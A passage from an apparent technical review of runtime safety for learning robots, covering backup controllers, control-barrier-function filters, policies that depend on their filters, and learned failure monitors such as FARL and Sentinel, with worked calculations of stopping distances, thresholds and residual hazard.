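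They interpret the fall in λ as a sign that the policy was becoming safer and more capable. That is likely at least partly right, because a policy that keeps the pole near upright rarely needs the backup. But λ also falls when p rises, even if the cart visits exactly the same states. Telling the two apart would require data on how often the cart came close to its limits. The test also provides little evidence about unknown ground, because a cart-pole runs on a track and is about as well understood as a moving machine can be.

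### What the backup's model has to include

*Runtime Learning Machine* says the backup controller's model can come from published models of legged robots, drones and cars. These describe the machine well, but the ground is harder to model. Each time the backup takes over, Real-DRL updates its model from the robot's state, such as its height and speed. That state does not include the friction of wet leaves, so the proof accounts for friction only as model error.

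The proof then has to limit how much harm this error can do. Let E be the robot's weighted squared distance from the backup's target, scaled so that the proof applies while E is below 1. Mao and colleagues show that at each time step

E(next) < αE(now) + c

where α is a number below 1 that describes how strongly the backup corrects the robot, and c grows with the largest possible model error. Take α = 0.8 and c = 0.1. A robot that starts at the edge, with E = 1, must be below 0.9 after one step and below 0.82 after two, and the limit settles at 0.5. With c = 0.3, E could reach 1.1 after one step, and the guarantee is gone. The backup can do without an accurate model of the ice, but somebody has to know the worst that the ice could do.

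Mao and colleagues accept that this assumption will not always hold, such as in snow squalls and natural disasters. To compensate, their system compares the robot's predicted motion with its measured motion. If the difference is too large, the backup controller adds a correction to its next command. This should help with a steady disturbance such as an extra load.

The correction will help less with a sudden error, because the method assumes that the error barely changes between measurements. When a foot breaks through a crust of snow, the error changes at once. The correction is also added to a command that was proven to stay within the motors' limits, but the proof does not cover the total. If the feet have no grip, a larger command may only make them slip faster.

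The monitor also needs accurate measurements. *Runtime Learning Machine* assumes that sensors, mechanical parts and computers work correctly. If the robot mismeasures its distance from a branch, the monitor will apply the switching rule correctly but to the wrong state.

### States with no recovery

A backup controller cannot get a robot out of terrain that exceeds its physical abilities. CogRun's robot entered such a dead zone in the forest on one trip in 20, although its backup was working. The robot has to recognise these places before it enters them, but CogRun's safety set covers only obstacle distance and body height, not the ground ahead. The robot may therefore meet both conditions until it steps into a hole hidden under leaves.

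Real-DRL calculates its backup controller's gains by solving a set of matrix inequalities, and its safety theorem applies only if a solution exists. If none exists, the robot needs another fallback. A slow wheeled robot on level ground can usually stop, but a legged robot risks falling if it freezes mid-stride, so its least harmful option may be to lower its body or fall away from people.

Moving obstacles can also block a recovery that was possible a moment earlier. Cao and colleagues simulated a cart with two obstacles moving along its track. AutoSafe updated the recoverable set as the obstacles moved, and the cart reached its target without a violation. But if the obstacles closed in from both sides, the set would become empty, and no switching rule could help. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles and disturbances may require the backup to adapt during operation, which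 would make the trusted part of the system harder to verify.

### How delay uses up the margin

The braking condition assumed that the robot brakes immediately. If sensing, computing and the motors together take a time T to respond, the condition becomes

d > vT + v² / (2b)

With T = 0.1 seconds and the earlier braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, CogRun's distance of 1.2 metres is safe at speeds up to 2 metres per second. If wet leaves halve the braking rate, a robot at that speed needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the tree. CogRun's limit is the same at every speed, so it marks recoverable states only if the robot is moving slowly enough for the ground it is on.

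Real-DRL's monitor allows for delay by triggering the backup at a boundary inside the true safety limits. Mao and colleagues say the buffer between the two has to cover delays that include computing time, communication, sampling and motor response. Suppose the robot's body may drop by 0.15 metres and the monitor reacts at 80% of that. If the body is sinking at half a metre per second, it covers the remaining 0.03 metres in 60 milliseconds. Calculating new gains takes 10 to 40 milliseconds, which could use up to two-thirds of that time before the backup gave its first command. Mao and colleagues call the calculation time negligible, but they have also written a faster program that cut it from 49 to 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

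Learning can also make a buffer too small. The buffer has to cover the farthest the robot can travel before the backup responds, so it depends on the learned policy, although the recoverable set does not. CogRun's reward favours speed, and its robot got faster. A buffer sized for the robot's first cautious trips may be too small after fifty trips. Engineers could avoid this by capping the speed or by calculating the buffer for the fastest motion the motors allow, though both would reduce performance. Another option, which *Runtime Learning Machine* and Real-DRL both leave to future work, is an early warning that predicts where the robot could be in the next moments, so that the backup can start before the robot reaches the boundary.

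## Filters that correct a learned controller's actions

A safety filter changes the learned policy's command only as much as a constraint requires, whereas a backup controller replaces the command entirely. Like a backup controller's monitor, the filter can stay the same while the policy keeps learning.

### How a barrier function limits an action

Many filters use a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. For a parcel arm that must keep away from the packer's bench, h could be the gripper's distance from the bench minus a 5 cm safety margin.

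In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in its safe set if h never falls while it is at zero. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it places no limit on how the arm approaches. The modern condition applies everywhere:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The arm may approach the margin, but it must slow down as it gets closer. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away and up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 cm away. If a sensor error lets the arm pass the margin, h is negative and the condition requires the arm to move back.

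The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

where u_policy is the action the policy proposed and u is the one the motors receive. Suppose the arm is 20 cm from the margin, and the policy proposes moving towards the bench at 1 metre per second and along it at 0.3. The filter cuts the first speed to 0.4 and leaves the second alone.

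This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. Real motors apply forces, and a fast arm may be unable to slow down as quickly as the condition demands. Ames and colleagues therefore also build h from a manoeuvre such as braking. They calculate what would happen if the robot began the manoeuvre now, and set h to the smallest clearance it would have along the way. For braking, h is simply the distance d minus the stopping distance at speed v and braking rate b:

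h = d − v² / (2b)

### Trials on an arm and a humanoid

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) applies such a filter to two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each policy outputs target joint positions, which a conventional controller converts into torques. The filter searches for joint accelerations as close as possible to those the torques would produce, while respecting limits on torque, joint position, joint speed and the distance between the robot's own parts. One version minimises the change in torque, and the other minimises the change in acceleration.

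For a joint moving towards its upper position limit, the constraint in its simplest form is

acceleration ≤ −λ · speed + (λ²/4) · distance to the limit

If λ is 10 per second and a joint is moving toward its limit at 0.5 radians per second, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 radians per second squared when it is 0.3 radians from the limit. At 0.1 radians from the limit, it must decelerate at 2.5 radians per second squared or more.

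The first robot was a Kinova arm with seven joints, running a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. It moved back and forth between two targets 20 cm apart. With the filter on, its path stayed within half a millimetre of its usual path. Muraccioli and colleagues then started the arm from a pose it had not started from in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's emergency shutdown. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit.

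The second was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its training had already discouraged violations of torque and joint-position limits by sometimes ending an attempt when one occurred. The robot walked for about a minute in each mode, and the researchers counted violations per second across all its joints.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, least change in torque | Filter, least change in acceleration |
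|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between body parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All limits | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Muraccioli and colleagues report the better result as a 92% reduction. Almost all of that reduction is in torque violations, and engineers can also limit torque more simply by capping the command. The filter made little difference to joint speed. One version had more speed violations than the policy alone, though a minute of walking is too short to tell whether that was chance. The unfiltered policy broke a torque limit about nine times a second even though it had trained with that limit, which shows how poorly limits learned in training can carry over to a real robot.

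The team measured how much the filter reduced performance in simulation, with 200 trials per controller. A trial ended when the robot fell, violated a joint or collision limit, or reached 60 seconds. On flat ground with an aggressive speed command, the unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended in a limit violation. With the filter, the median rose to about 3 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall. When the researchers let the unfiltered policy continue after violating limits, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one. On uneven ground, all controllers lasted 10 to 11 seconds, with no statistically significant difference between them.

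So the filter only slightly reduced the time the robot stayed on its feet, although this measure doesn't show how well the robot followed its commands. None of the filter's constraints concerned balance, so it didn't keep the robot upright, and none concerned people or furniture. These limits mainly protect the robot from damaging itself, and a humanoid that falls with every joint inside its permitted range can still injure somebody.

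### A stale model of the arm

The filter needs a model of the robot's mass and motors to find the permitted accelerations. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues improved it by hand and added an observer, a program that estimates unexplained forces by comparing the expected motion with the measured one. They show that if the remaining error changes a joint's acceleration by at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. For example, if δ = 2 and λ = 10, the joint can exceed its limit by at most 0.2 radians per second.

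An error of this kind can also appear after deployment, when the load changes or a brake wears. Suppose the parcel arm approaches the bench at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs

1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres

to stop. Then the warehouse starts handling heavier boxes, which reduce its braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, and it needs

1² / (2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.42 metres

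A filter with the old model still starts braking only when the arm is 0.25 metres from the edge of the bench, which is 0.17 metres too late. The arm reaches the edge at about 0.63 metres per second, with 40% of its kinetic energy left. The calculated h turns negative only once the arm is braking and slowing less than predicted, and by then the arm can no longer stop in time.

Engineers could avoid this by always assuming the weaker braking. The filter would then be safe with both loads, but it would slow the arm unnecessarily when the box is light. At any distance from the bench, the highest permitted speed would fall by about 23%. If the engineers also allowed for a load that cut braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the arm would need one metre to stop from its normal speed, which may be more room than the packing area has.

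A model that learns within limits could recover much of this loss. After each pick, the arm could make a gentle test stop well away from the packer and measure its braking rate, under three rules:

- The filter assumes 1.2 metres per second squared after every new pick until it has a measurement.
- It uses the low end of the measurement's uncertainty, and never a value above 2.
- If the low end is below 1.2, the arm puts the box down and stops, because the engineers have not assessed such a load.

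If the test stop with a light box gives 1.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the filter uses 1.8 and starts braking at 0.28 metres, which recovers 0.14 of the 0.17 metres. Only one number can change, and no measurement can make the filter more permissive than the original design. The rules still depend on an accurate test stop and on the load not shifting between the test and the approach.

*Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests a more elaborate filter on a simulated four-joint excavator arm. An observer estimates the disturbance on the arm, and the filter rebuilds its constraints from that estimate plus a margin for estimation error. The arm broke no constraints under strong disturbances and followed its path more closely than it did with a standard filter or one designed for the worst case. Like Real-DRL's proof, the guarantee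 requires a known limit on the error.

*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports physical trials in which a network learned the model's error online. The robot passed much closer to obstacles than it did with a fixed worst-case filter. This is the intended benefit, but it leaves less room for mistakes. When the network learned only online, its predictions closely matched the measured error from 35 seconds into the trial. A filter would need to keep its wide margin until then, and again after any sudden change.

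This kind of learning changes the component that is supposed to limit the learner. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by checking new values for the filter's settings before the filter uses them. During operation, the method proposes values, predicts their effects over a short period ahead, and rejects unsafe or unreliable ones. This should catch settings that would soon lead to trouble, provided the model used for the prediction is good enough.

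### When no action satisfies every constraint

According to Gao and colleagues, a barrier function guarantees safety only if the robot starts in a safe state, the barrier and model are valid, the timing is consistent, and some action within the motors' power meets all the constraints. The last condition can fail even when each constraint is reasonable on its own. Suppose the parcel arm must stay at least 30 cm from both the packer and a passing trolley. If the arm is between them when they are 50 cm apart, no position there meets both constraints.

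Muraccioli and colleagues encountered this problem only on simulated uneven ground, where the optimisation had no solution at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. They tried two responses. The first damped all the joints until a solution existed again, and the second let the learned policy act without the filter, with only a cap on torque. The robot stayed up slightly longer with the second response, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second response also removes the filter just when the robot is in difficulty, which would be hard to justify near people.

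Another option is to let each constraint fall short by a small amount, called slack, and penalise the total. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses this for simulated robots that may be coasting towards an obstacle too fast to satisfy their constraints. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the penalties determine how much each constraint falls short. Suppose the arm has to give up 10 cm of clearance between a packer and a stack of cartons. If the penalty is the square of each shortfall and both count equally, the arm gives up 5 cm on each side. If the packer's shortfall counts nine times as much, the arm gives up 1 cm on the packer's side and 9 cm on the cartons' side. Setting these weights is a safety decision and belongs in the hazard analysis.

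Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking the constraints, with position and collision limits above torque and speed limits. *FAITH* (2026) shows a humanoid acting on a similar ranking. The robot normally stays upright and outside a forbidden region. When somebody pushes it too hard for it to do both, it lets itself fall away from the region while protecting its head and hands. This is sensible if the region contains a person and the floor on the other side is empty.

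Some filters search for a permitted action and can miss one that exists. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of steps towards a permitted action and, if it finds none, switches to a learned fallback policy, which needs its own safety evidence.

A filter can also leave a robot unable to do its task because none of the actions it permits are useful. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filtering can make a stable controller circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. If a post stands directly between the parcel arm and its target, the filter may stop the arm by cancelling every forward movement. A worker who thinks the arm has jammed may reach in, and it may start again as soon as a small disturbance moves it out of line with the post. Chen and colleagues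 removed some of these resting points in simulation by tuning the controller and filter together. Further learning would undo that tuning, so engineers would have to repeat it after each update.

### Quantities the robot cannot measure

A filter can enforce a constraint only if the robot can measure or estimate every quantity in it. The H1 has no sensors to measure the force of the ground on its feet, so Muraccioli and colleagues estimated it from the torque at each knee, assuming that the feet did not slip. Their estimate of outside forces also lags when a foot strikes the ground, which they think contributed to the remaining speed violations. If a policy learned to walk faster, the robot's feet would strike the ground harder and more often, which could make this estimate worse even if the filter stayed the same.

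Some quantities have no useful substitute. If a carton hides the packer's hand from the camera, the arm has no distance to put into h, and the filter permits a movement that it would otherwise block. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such filters, notes a related problem, which is that nobody can say exactly which actions are unsafe when the surroundings are partly unknown. Engineers can add a margin for the unknown part, but a margin wide enough for a hand that might be behind any carton would stop the packing line.

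### Policies that need their filter

A policy that learns with a filter in place may become unsafe without it. Gadipudi and colleagues used a filter while training policies for teams of simulated robots crossing a shared space, then removed it. With three robots and four obstacles, robots trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method had a collision in 98.3% of episodes, although every robot reached its goal.

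They give two reasons. The first is that the correction hides which proposals were dangerous, the same problem Cao and colleagues found with abrupt switching. If a robot proposes to drive straight at its neighbour and the filter steers it around, the learning algorithm can credit the dangerous proposal with the good result. The second is that the filter prevents near misses, so the training data contain almost no examples of how to get out of one.

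Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem by training the policy on the corrected actions instead of its proposals. For the second, they create artificial near-collisions, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to do the same. They tested the changes separately and together, with 300 simulated episodes for each result. The test with 16 robots used policies trained with only three robots.

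| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Corrected actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard method plus invented near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| Corrected actions plus invented near-collisions | 0% | 7% |

The invented near-collisions account for most of the improvement with 16 robots. Across six training settings, policies that had both changes and used only nearby information had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. By the 3/n rule, the average collision rate across those settings could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. In flight tests with three to five small drones, all the drones reached their goals without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

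They remove the filter because it needs the position and proposed action of every robot in the team, and with 20 robots its calculation takes a third of the time available at each step. A policy's dependence on its filter matters less if the filter can stay on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that a policy may become dependent, but does not treat this as a problem when the same filter remains in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a policy trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind.

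Adding a filter only after training has its own drawbacks. The same paper cites earlier findings that a policy that does not account for its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions, and *FAITH* found that task performance fell when the policy did not train through the filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a further problem for vision-language-action models, which is that the filter's corrections can push the robot into situations that the model's demonstrations barely covered. That paper proposes training on demonstrations that complete the task along several different paths, so that the model can continue from wherever the filter leaves the robot.

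These results matter for a robot that learns in service because its filter is normally on while it learns, so its unfiltered behaviour could get steadily worse without causing any recorded accidents. Suppose a software fault disables the filter for one task in 10,000. A policy that collides in 98.3% of unfiltered tasks would then have a collision about once in 10,000 tasks, while one that collides in 8% would have one in 125,000. A release gate could detect the difference by running each candidate in simulation without its filter. It should also retest the policy whenever engineers change the filter, since the policy learned under the old one.

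### Certifying the filter and leaving the learner uncertified

If a filter works whatever action the policy proposes, certifying the filter may be enough. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make this case in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, arguing that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a large neural network, that formal proof is impractical at that size, and that restricting the network until it can be certified removes much of its value. They would instead put a conventional safety layer outside the network. Because that layer treats the network as a black box, the safety argument does not depend on whether the network keeps learning.

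The argument is strongest when the safety layer is fully independent, like the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the learned controller behaves badly, the plant stops more often, which is a problem of reliability rather than safety. Where no independent layer exists, Winther and Fredriksen propose a design much like Simplex, with the existing conventional controller as the backup. Somebody then has to show that:

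1. The monitor detects that the system has left its set bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The conventional controller can keep the system safe from that point.
3. Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the conventional controller fail.

The paper cites control barrier functions as one way to support the first two claims, and acknowledges that the approach depends on how fast the system can change state. It presents an argument about design, reports no experiment, and does not cover how people interact with the AI.

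This seems the right approach for a hazard such as an arm that moves too fast near a bench. But a filter that is a separate component may not be independent of the learned policy. Muraccioli and colleagues used the same imperfect model of the H1 to train the policy and to run the filter, so an error in the model's value for the robot's mass could affect both. Many learning robots also have no conventional controller to return to. A laundry-folding robot can stop, but it has no older program that can safely finish folding the shirt.

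The main objection is that some risk controls need information from inside the learned system. For example, a robot setting down a cup of hot tea might mistake somebody's lap for a table while its speed, torque and arm position are all within their limits. To prevent this, a control needs information about how the policy has classified the surface, or at least a signal that the network is processing something unfamiliar. Winther and Fredriksen suggest radar or laser sensors with simple rules for avoiding collisions. These sensors can detect an object but often can't identify it.

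A second camera system outside the policy could identify the lap, but it would probably be a neural network too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes a filter, VLSA, that uses vision-language reasoning to construct its geometric constraints. The optimisation in such a filter may be provably correct, but the constraints can still be wrong if the network misidentifies an object. Certifying the filter therefore requires assessing a learned system.

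Könighofer and colleagues describe methods that monitor a network's internal activity, such as checking whether neuron activations fall outside the range seen in training. They warn that uncertainty estimates are still unreliable and that a network can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar input. These methods therefore offer much weaker evidence than a barrier function with a valid model, but they can cover hazards for which nobody can write a barrier function. A robot that handles hot tea near people needs both, and the external speed limit must stay in force even when the internal check raises no alarm.

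## Failure predictors that stop a learning robot arm

A filter built on a physical model can hold an arm to a speed limit, but some failures, such as tipping over a glass, are hard to predict with equations. A failure predictor learns from recorded examples to recognise when such a failure seems close, then stops the arm or gives control to a recovery policy. Engineers usually train or calibrate the predictor for one version of the robot's policy, so each policy update can make those recordings outdated.

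### Failures that need a person

Reinforcement learning needs bad actions as well as good ones, and on a real bench a bad action can break a glass or push a part out of reach. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls such outcomes intervention-requiring failures, because a person has to put things right.

Starting from good demonstrations doesn't remove the problem, since further learning makes the robot vary its actions at random again. Suppose an arm pushes a glass along a path 2 cm from a wall, and exploration shifts each push sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. These shifts will make the glass hit the wall in about 2.3% of pushes.

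### How FARL predicts a failure and takes over

Li and colleagues' method is called FARL, for Failure-Aware Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning. Before the robot starts learning by trial and error, they train three components on recordings:

- a task policy, from demonstrations of the task
- a recovery policy, from demonstrations of how to avoid or escape a near-failure
- a world model, which predicts what will follow an action, from both successful and failed attempts.

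The world model serves as a safety critic, a network that rates how dangerous an action is. At each step of learning on the robot:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the state that would result. The task policy proposes its next action for that predicted state, and so on for a small number of steps, H.
3. The world model estimates a failure cost C for each step, where 1 means failure and 0 means none, and adds them up:

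risk = C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … + γᴴC_H

4. If the risk is no higher than a set threshold, the arm performs the proposed action. Otherwise it performs the recovery policy's action.

The constant γ is below 1, so failures predicted sooner count for more than those predicted later. With γ = 0.9 and predicted costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.6 over three successive steps, the risk is 0.09 + 0.486, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the recovery policy would take over.

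The task policy then learns from the action the arm actually performed, as Gadipudi and colleagues' robots learned from filtered actions. Li and colleagues argue mathematically that this can improve task performance as well as safety. Their proof assumes that safe actions are also better for the task on average, and that the recovery policy nearly always supplies a safe action. It includes an error rate for the recovery policy but not for the critic, which could miss a dangerous action.

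The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns. Li and colleagues did not update the recovery policy because they had little failure data, and they found that exploration was safer with it fixed. The forecast uses the latest task policy, so if an update makes the arm push harder, the forecast includes the harder pushes. But the world model can predict the effects of those pushes only if the recordings made before learning contained something similar.

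### Trials in simulation and on a Franka arm

Li and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a mistake would require a person to intervene. The arm had to push a puck without losing it over a boundary, knock a ball into a goal without losing it, push a fragile object to a target behind a wall, and push an object past a vase. They compared FARL with Uni-O4, the learning method it extends, which has no failure avoidance. Over a million steps of learning, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4 on average, and the largest reduction on any one task was 65.8%.

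They also replaced parts of FARL to see which mattered. In one variant, a simpler critic from an earlier method, Recovery RL, estimated the chance of failure without predicting the steps in between. In another, a planner replaced the recovery policy. It sampled many action sequences, discarded those the world model rated too risky and chose the most rewarding of the rest.

| Failed episodes in a million steps | FARL | Simpler critic | Planner for recovery |
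|---|---|---|---|
| Puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts helped most with the rolling ball, where the effect of a mistake appears after a short delay. On the vase task, the differences were smaller than the variation between FARL's runs. Even with every part in place, FARL failed between 879 and 3,393 times per task, and each failure on a real bench would have required help.

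FARL's returns (the total reward per episode) were similar to or higher than Uni-O4's. Three standard safe-learning methods, which build a limit on failures into the learning objective, did far worse from the same starting policy. On the fragile-object task, FARL's average return was 3,220, while theirs were 269, −279 and −995. Li and colleagues think those objectives pull the policy away from what it learned from demonstrations.

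They then ran three tasks on a real Franka arm, with 50 learning episodes each. The arm pushed an object past a wall, which they treated as a fragile object, pushed another around a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf. They report 73.1% fewer failures than with Uni-O4. Their chart counts failing state-action pairs rather than failed episodes, so one long scrape along the wall may count several times. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many fewer objects a person would have had to replace.

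Li and colleagues also report that performance on the real arm improved by 11.3% on average, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting returns. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained 15.0%, but it started lower on all three tasks. After learning, FARL had the higher return on two tasks and Uni-O4 on one, though the returns varied widely. Avoiding failures therefore does not appear to have noticeably held back learning.

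Preparation took only 30 to 60 minutes per task, during which a person steered the arm by remote control to record all three kinds of demonstration. To record failures, the operator steered the arm into states where they expected it to fail. This is a sensible way to collect dangerous examples without waiting for accidents, but it covers only failures that somebody thought of. In simulation, Li and colleagues instead added random noise to the starting policy and recorded what went wrong. Those recordings should closely resemble early exploration but be less like the robot's behaviour after its policy has changed a lot.

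The share of impending failures that the critic caught is not reported, either for the start of learning or for later. Fewer failures over a million steps suggest that the fixed critic stayed useful for at least part of that time. But the totals would look much the same if it had caught most failures early on and far fewer by the end.

### Setting an alarm threshold from successful runs

FARL needs examples of failure, which are hard to get for a robot already at work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes Sentinel, a runtime monitor that needs only successful runs and a description of the task. Such monitors suit policies too large for formal proof, but the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that this scalability comes with weaker guarantees.

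Part of Sentinel, called STAC, looks for plans that keep changing. The policies Agia studied plan 16 actions at a time, perform the first four or eight, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. In a familiar situation the overlapping parts agree. If the arm plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, it is probably in trouble. These policies generate plans from random noise, and two single plans can differ by chance. STAC therefore draws many plans each time, up to 256, and measures the difference D between the two collections. It adds up the differences during the run:

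score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Agia sets the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that works for any distribution of scores. Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest of their final scores. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest final score. The new run therefore has at most a one-in-20 chance of passing the threshold. Because the score never falls during a run, this 5% limit covers false alarms throughout the run.

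With M successful runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 50 runs and δ = 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. Agia's test on a real robot used ten successful runs, for which k would be 11. There is no eleventh score, so the 5% guarantee could not apply. The lowest rate that ten runs can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%. Agia also points out that the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so any one set may give a higher rate.

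### No limit on missed failures

The calibration uses no failed runs, so it can't limit the share of failures that pass without an alarm. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any limit on false alarms. Agia says that the method is not guaranteed to detect failures, and that a guarantee would require data from failed runs or assumptions about them.

Two of Agia's simulated tasks show that a monitor can raise few false alarms and still miss most failures. When two robots closed the lids of a box, STAC raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs and caught 99% of failures. When they covered a box with a blanket, it raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs but caught only 12% of failures. In the blanket task, the robots often put the blanket in the wrong place while following consistent plans.

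For failures of this kind, Sentinel adds a vision-language model that uses video of the run to classify whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two parts caught 88% of the blanket failures and raised false alarms in 11% of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true miss rate could still be about a quarter.

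An alarm can also come too late. Agia counts a failure as caught if the alarm sounds at any time during the failed run, and acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. One of the vision-language models took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to stop a glass from falling, though soon enough to correct a misplaced blanket.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates safety claims that rest on formal guarantees, on statistics and on experiments alone. By that standard, conformal calibration gives statistical evidence about needless stops, but the evidence about missed failures comes from experiments alone for both Sentinel and FARL. The paper also describes interventions triggered by a robot's uncertainty as immature.

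### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor's hit rate doesn't say how much danger is left. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that do more. They wrote them for models that interpret sensor data, but the same comparisons work for a robot's policy. Let S be a score for the safety of everything that follows a decision, and M a score for progress with the job. Averaged over the situations the robot will meet:

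Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

Residual hazard = S with perfect decisions − S with the monitor

Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. Because this residual hazard is a quantity, it is closer to what ISO calls residual risk than to what ISO calls a hazard.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian. Without the monitor, 15% of the 53 runs with faults such as smoke or sun flare in the camera image led to an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, so safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%, because it stopped the car so often. When they scored the same monitor only on whether it detected recognition errors, the residual hazard was 0.060 and the availability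 cost was just 0.065.

Unnecessary stops can also cause harm. In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone must make an emergency landing, and a monitor that rejects a safe landing place may force it down somewhere worse. An arm that halts while pouring hot water has a similar problem. They stress that their results hold only for a particular model in particular conditions, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model.

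### A better policy with a higher residual hazard

Suppose a parcel-handling arm makes 1,000 runs before a policy update and 1,000 after. Each dangerous failure the monitor misses counts as 1, and every alarm comes in time to prevent harm. The update removes many old failures but introduces new ones that look unlike anything in the monitor's training data.

| | Before the update | After the update |
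|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures by the policy | 50 | 30 |
| Caught by the monitor | 40 | 12 |
| Missed | 10 | 18 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% |
| Safety gain | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| Residual hazard | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The policy fails 40% less often, yet the residual hazard rises by 80%. If p is the policy's failure rate and c is the share of failures the monitor catches, then

residual hazard = p(1 − c)

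To keep the residual hazard at 0.010 after the update, the monitor would have to catch 20 of the 30 failures.

The warehouse could easily mistake this for progress. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, total alarms fall from about 88 to about 61. The arm stops less often and drops fewer parcels in testing. Missed failures rise from 10 to 18, but even with 1,000 runs on each side, a rise that small could be due to chance.

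But a lower hit rate doesn't always mean more danger. Suppose the arm learns mainly from failures that set off the alarm, and so eliminates 30 of the 40 that the monitor detects but none of the ten it misses. The monitor now detects ten of the remaining 20 failures, or 50% instead of 80%, but the residual hazard is still 0.010. Engineers therefore need to track how many failures the monitor misses, as well as the percentage it detects.

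STAC's threshold could go out of date just because a robot gets faster. For example, if a normal run lasts 30 seconds and adds one point per second, the threshold might be 33. A failing run that adds 1.5 points per second would then set off the alarm after 22 seconds. If an updated policy finishes in 20 seconds, a failing run would reach only 30 points in that time, and the alarm would not sound. Learning often makes robots faster, as it did with the AgiBot fleet.

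### Measurements after a policy changes

Very little published research measures how well a robot's failure monitor works from one policy update to the next. The most direct evidence comes from *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which uses recorded runs of real robots with four different vision-language-action models. It scores how well a monitor ranks failed runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed monitor scored 0.62 on the task its developers had fitted it to and 0.536 after a switch.

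The monitor was weak before the switch and close to useless after it. But the switches in these trials included changes of task as well as policy version, so the drop does not isolate the effect of an update. A ranking score also does not show whether the alarm threshold still works. If an update halved the monitor's score for every run, the ranking would stay the same, but every score might fall below the threshold and the alarm would not sound.

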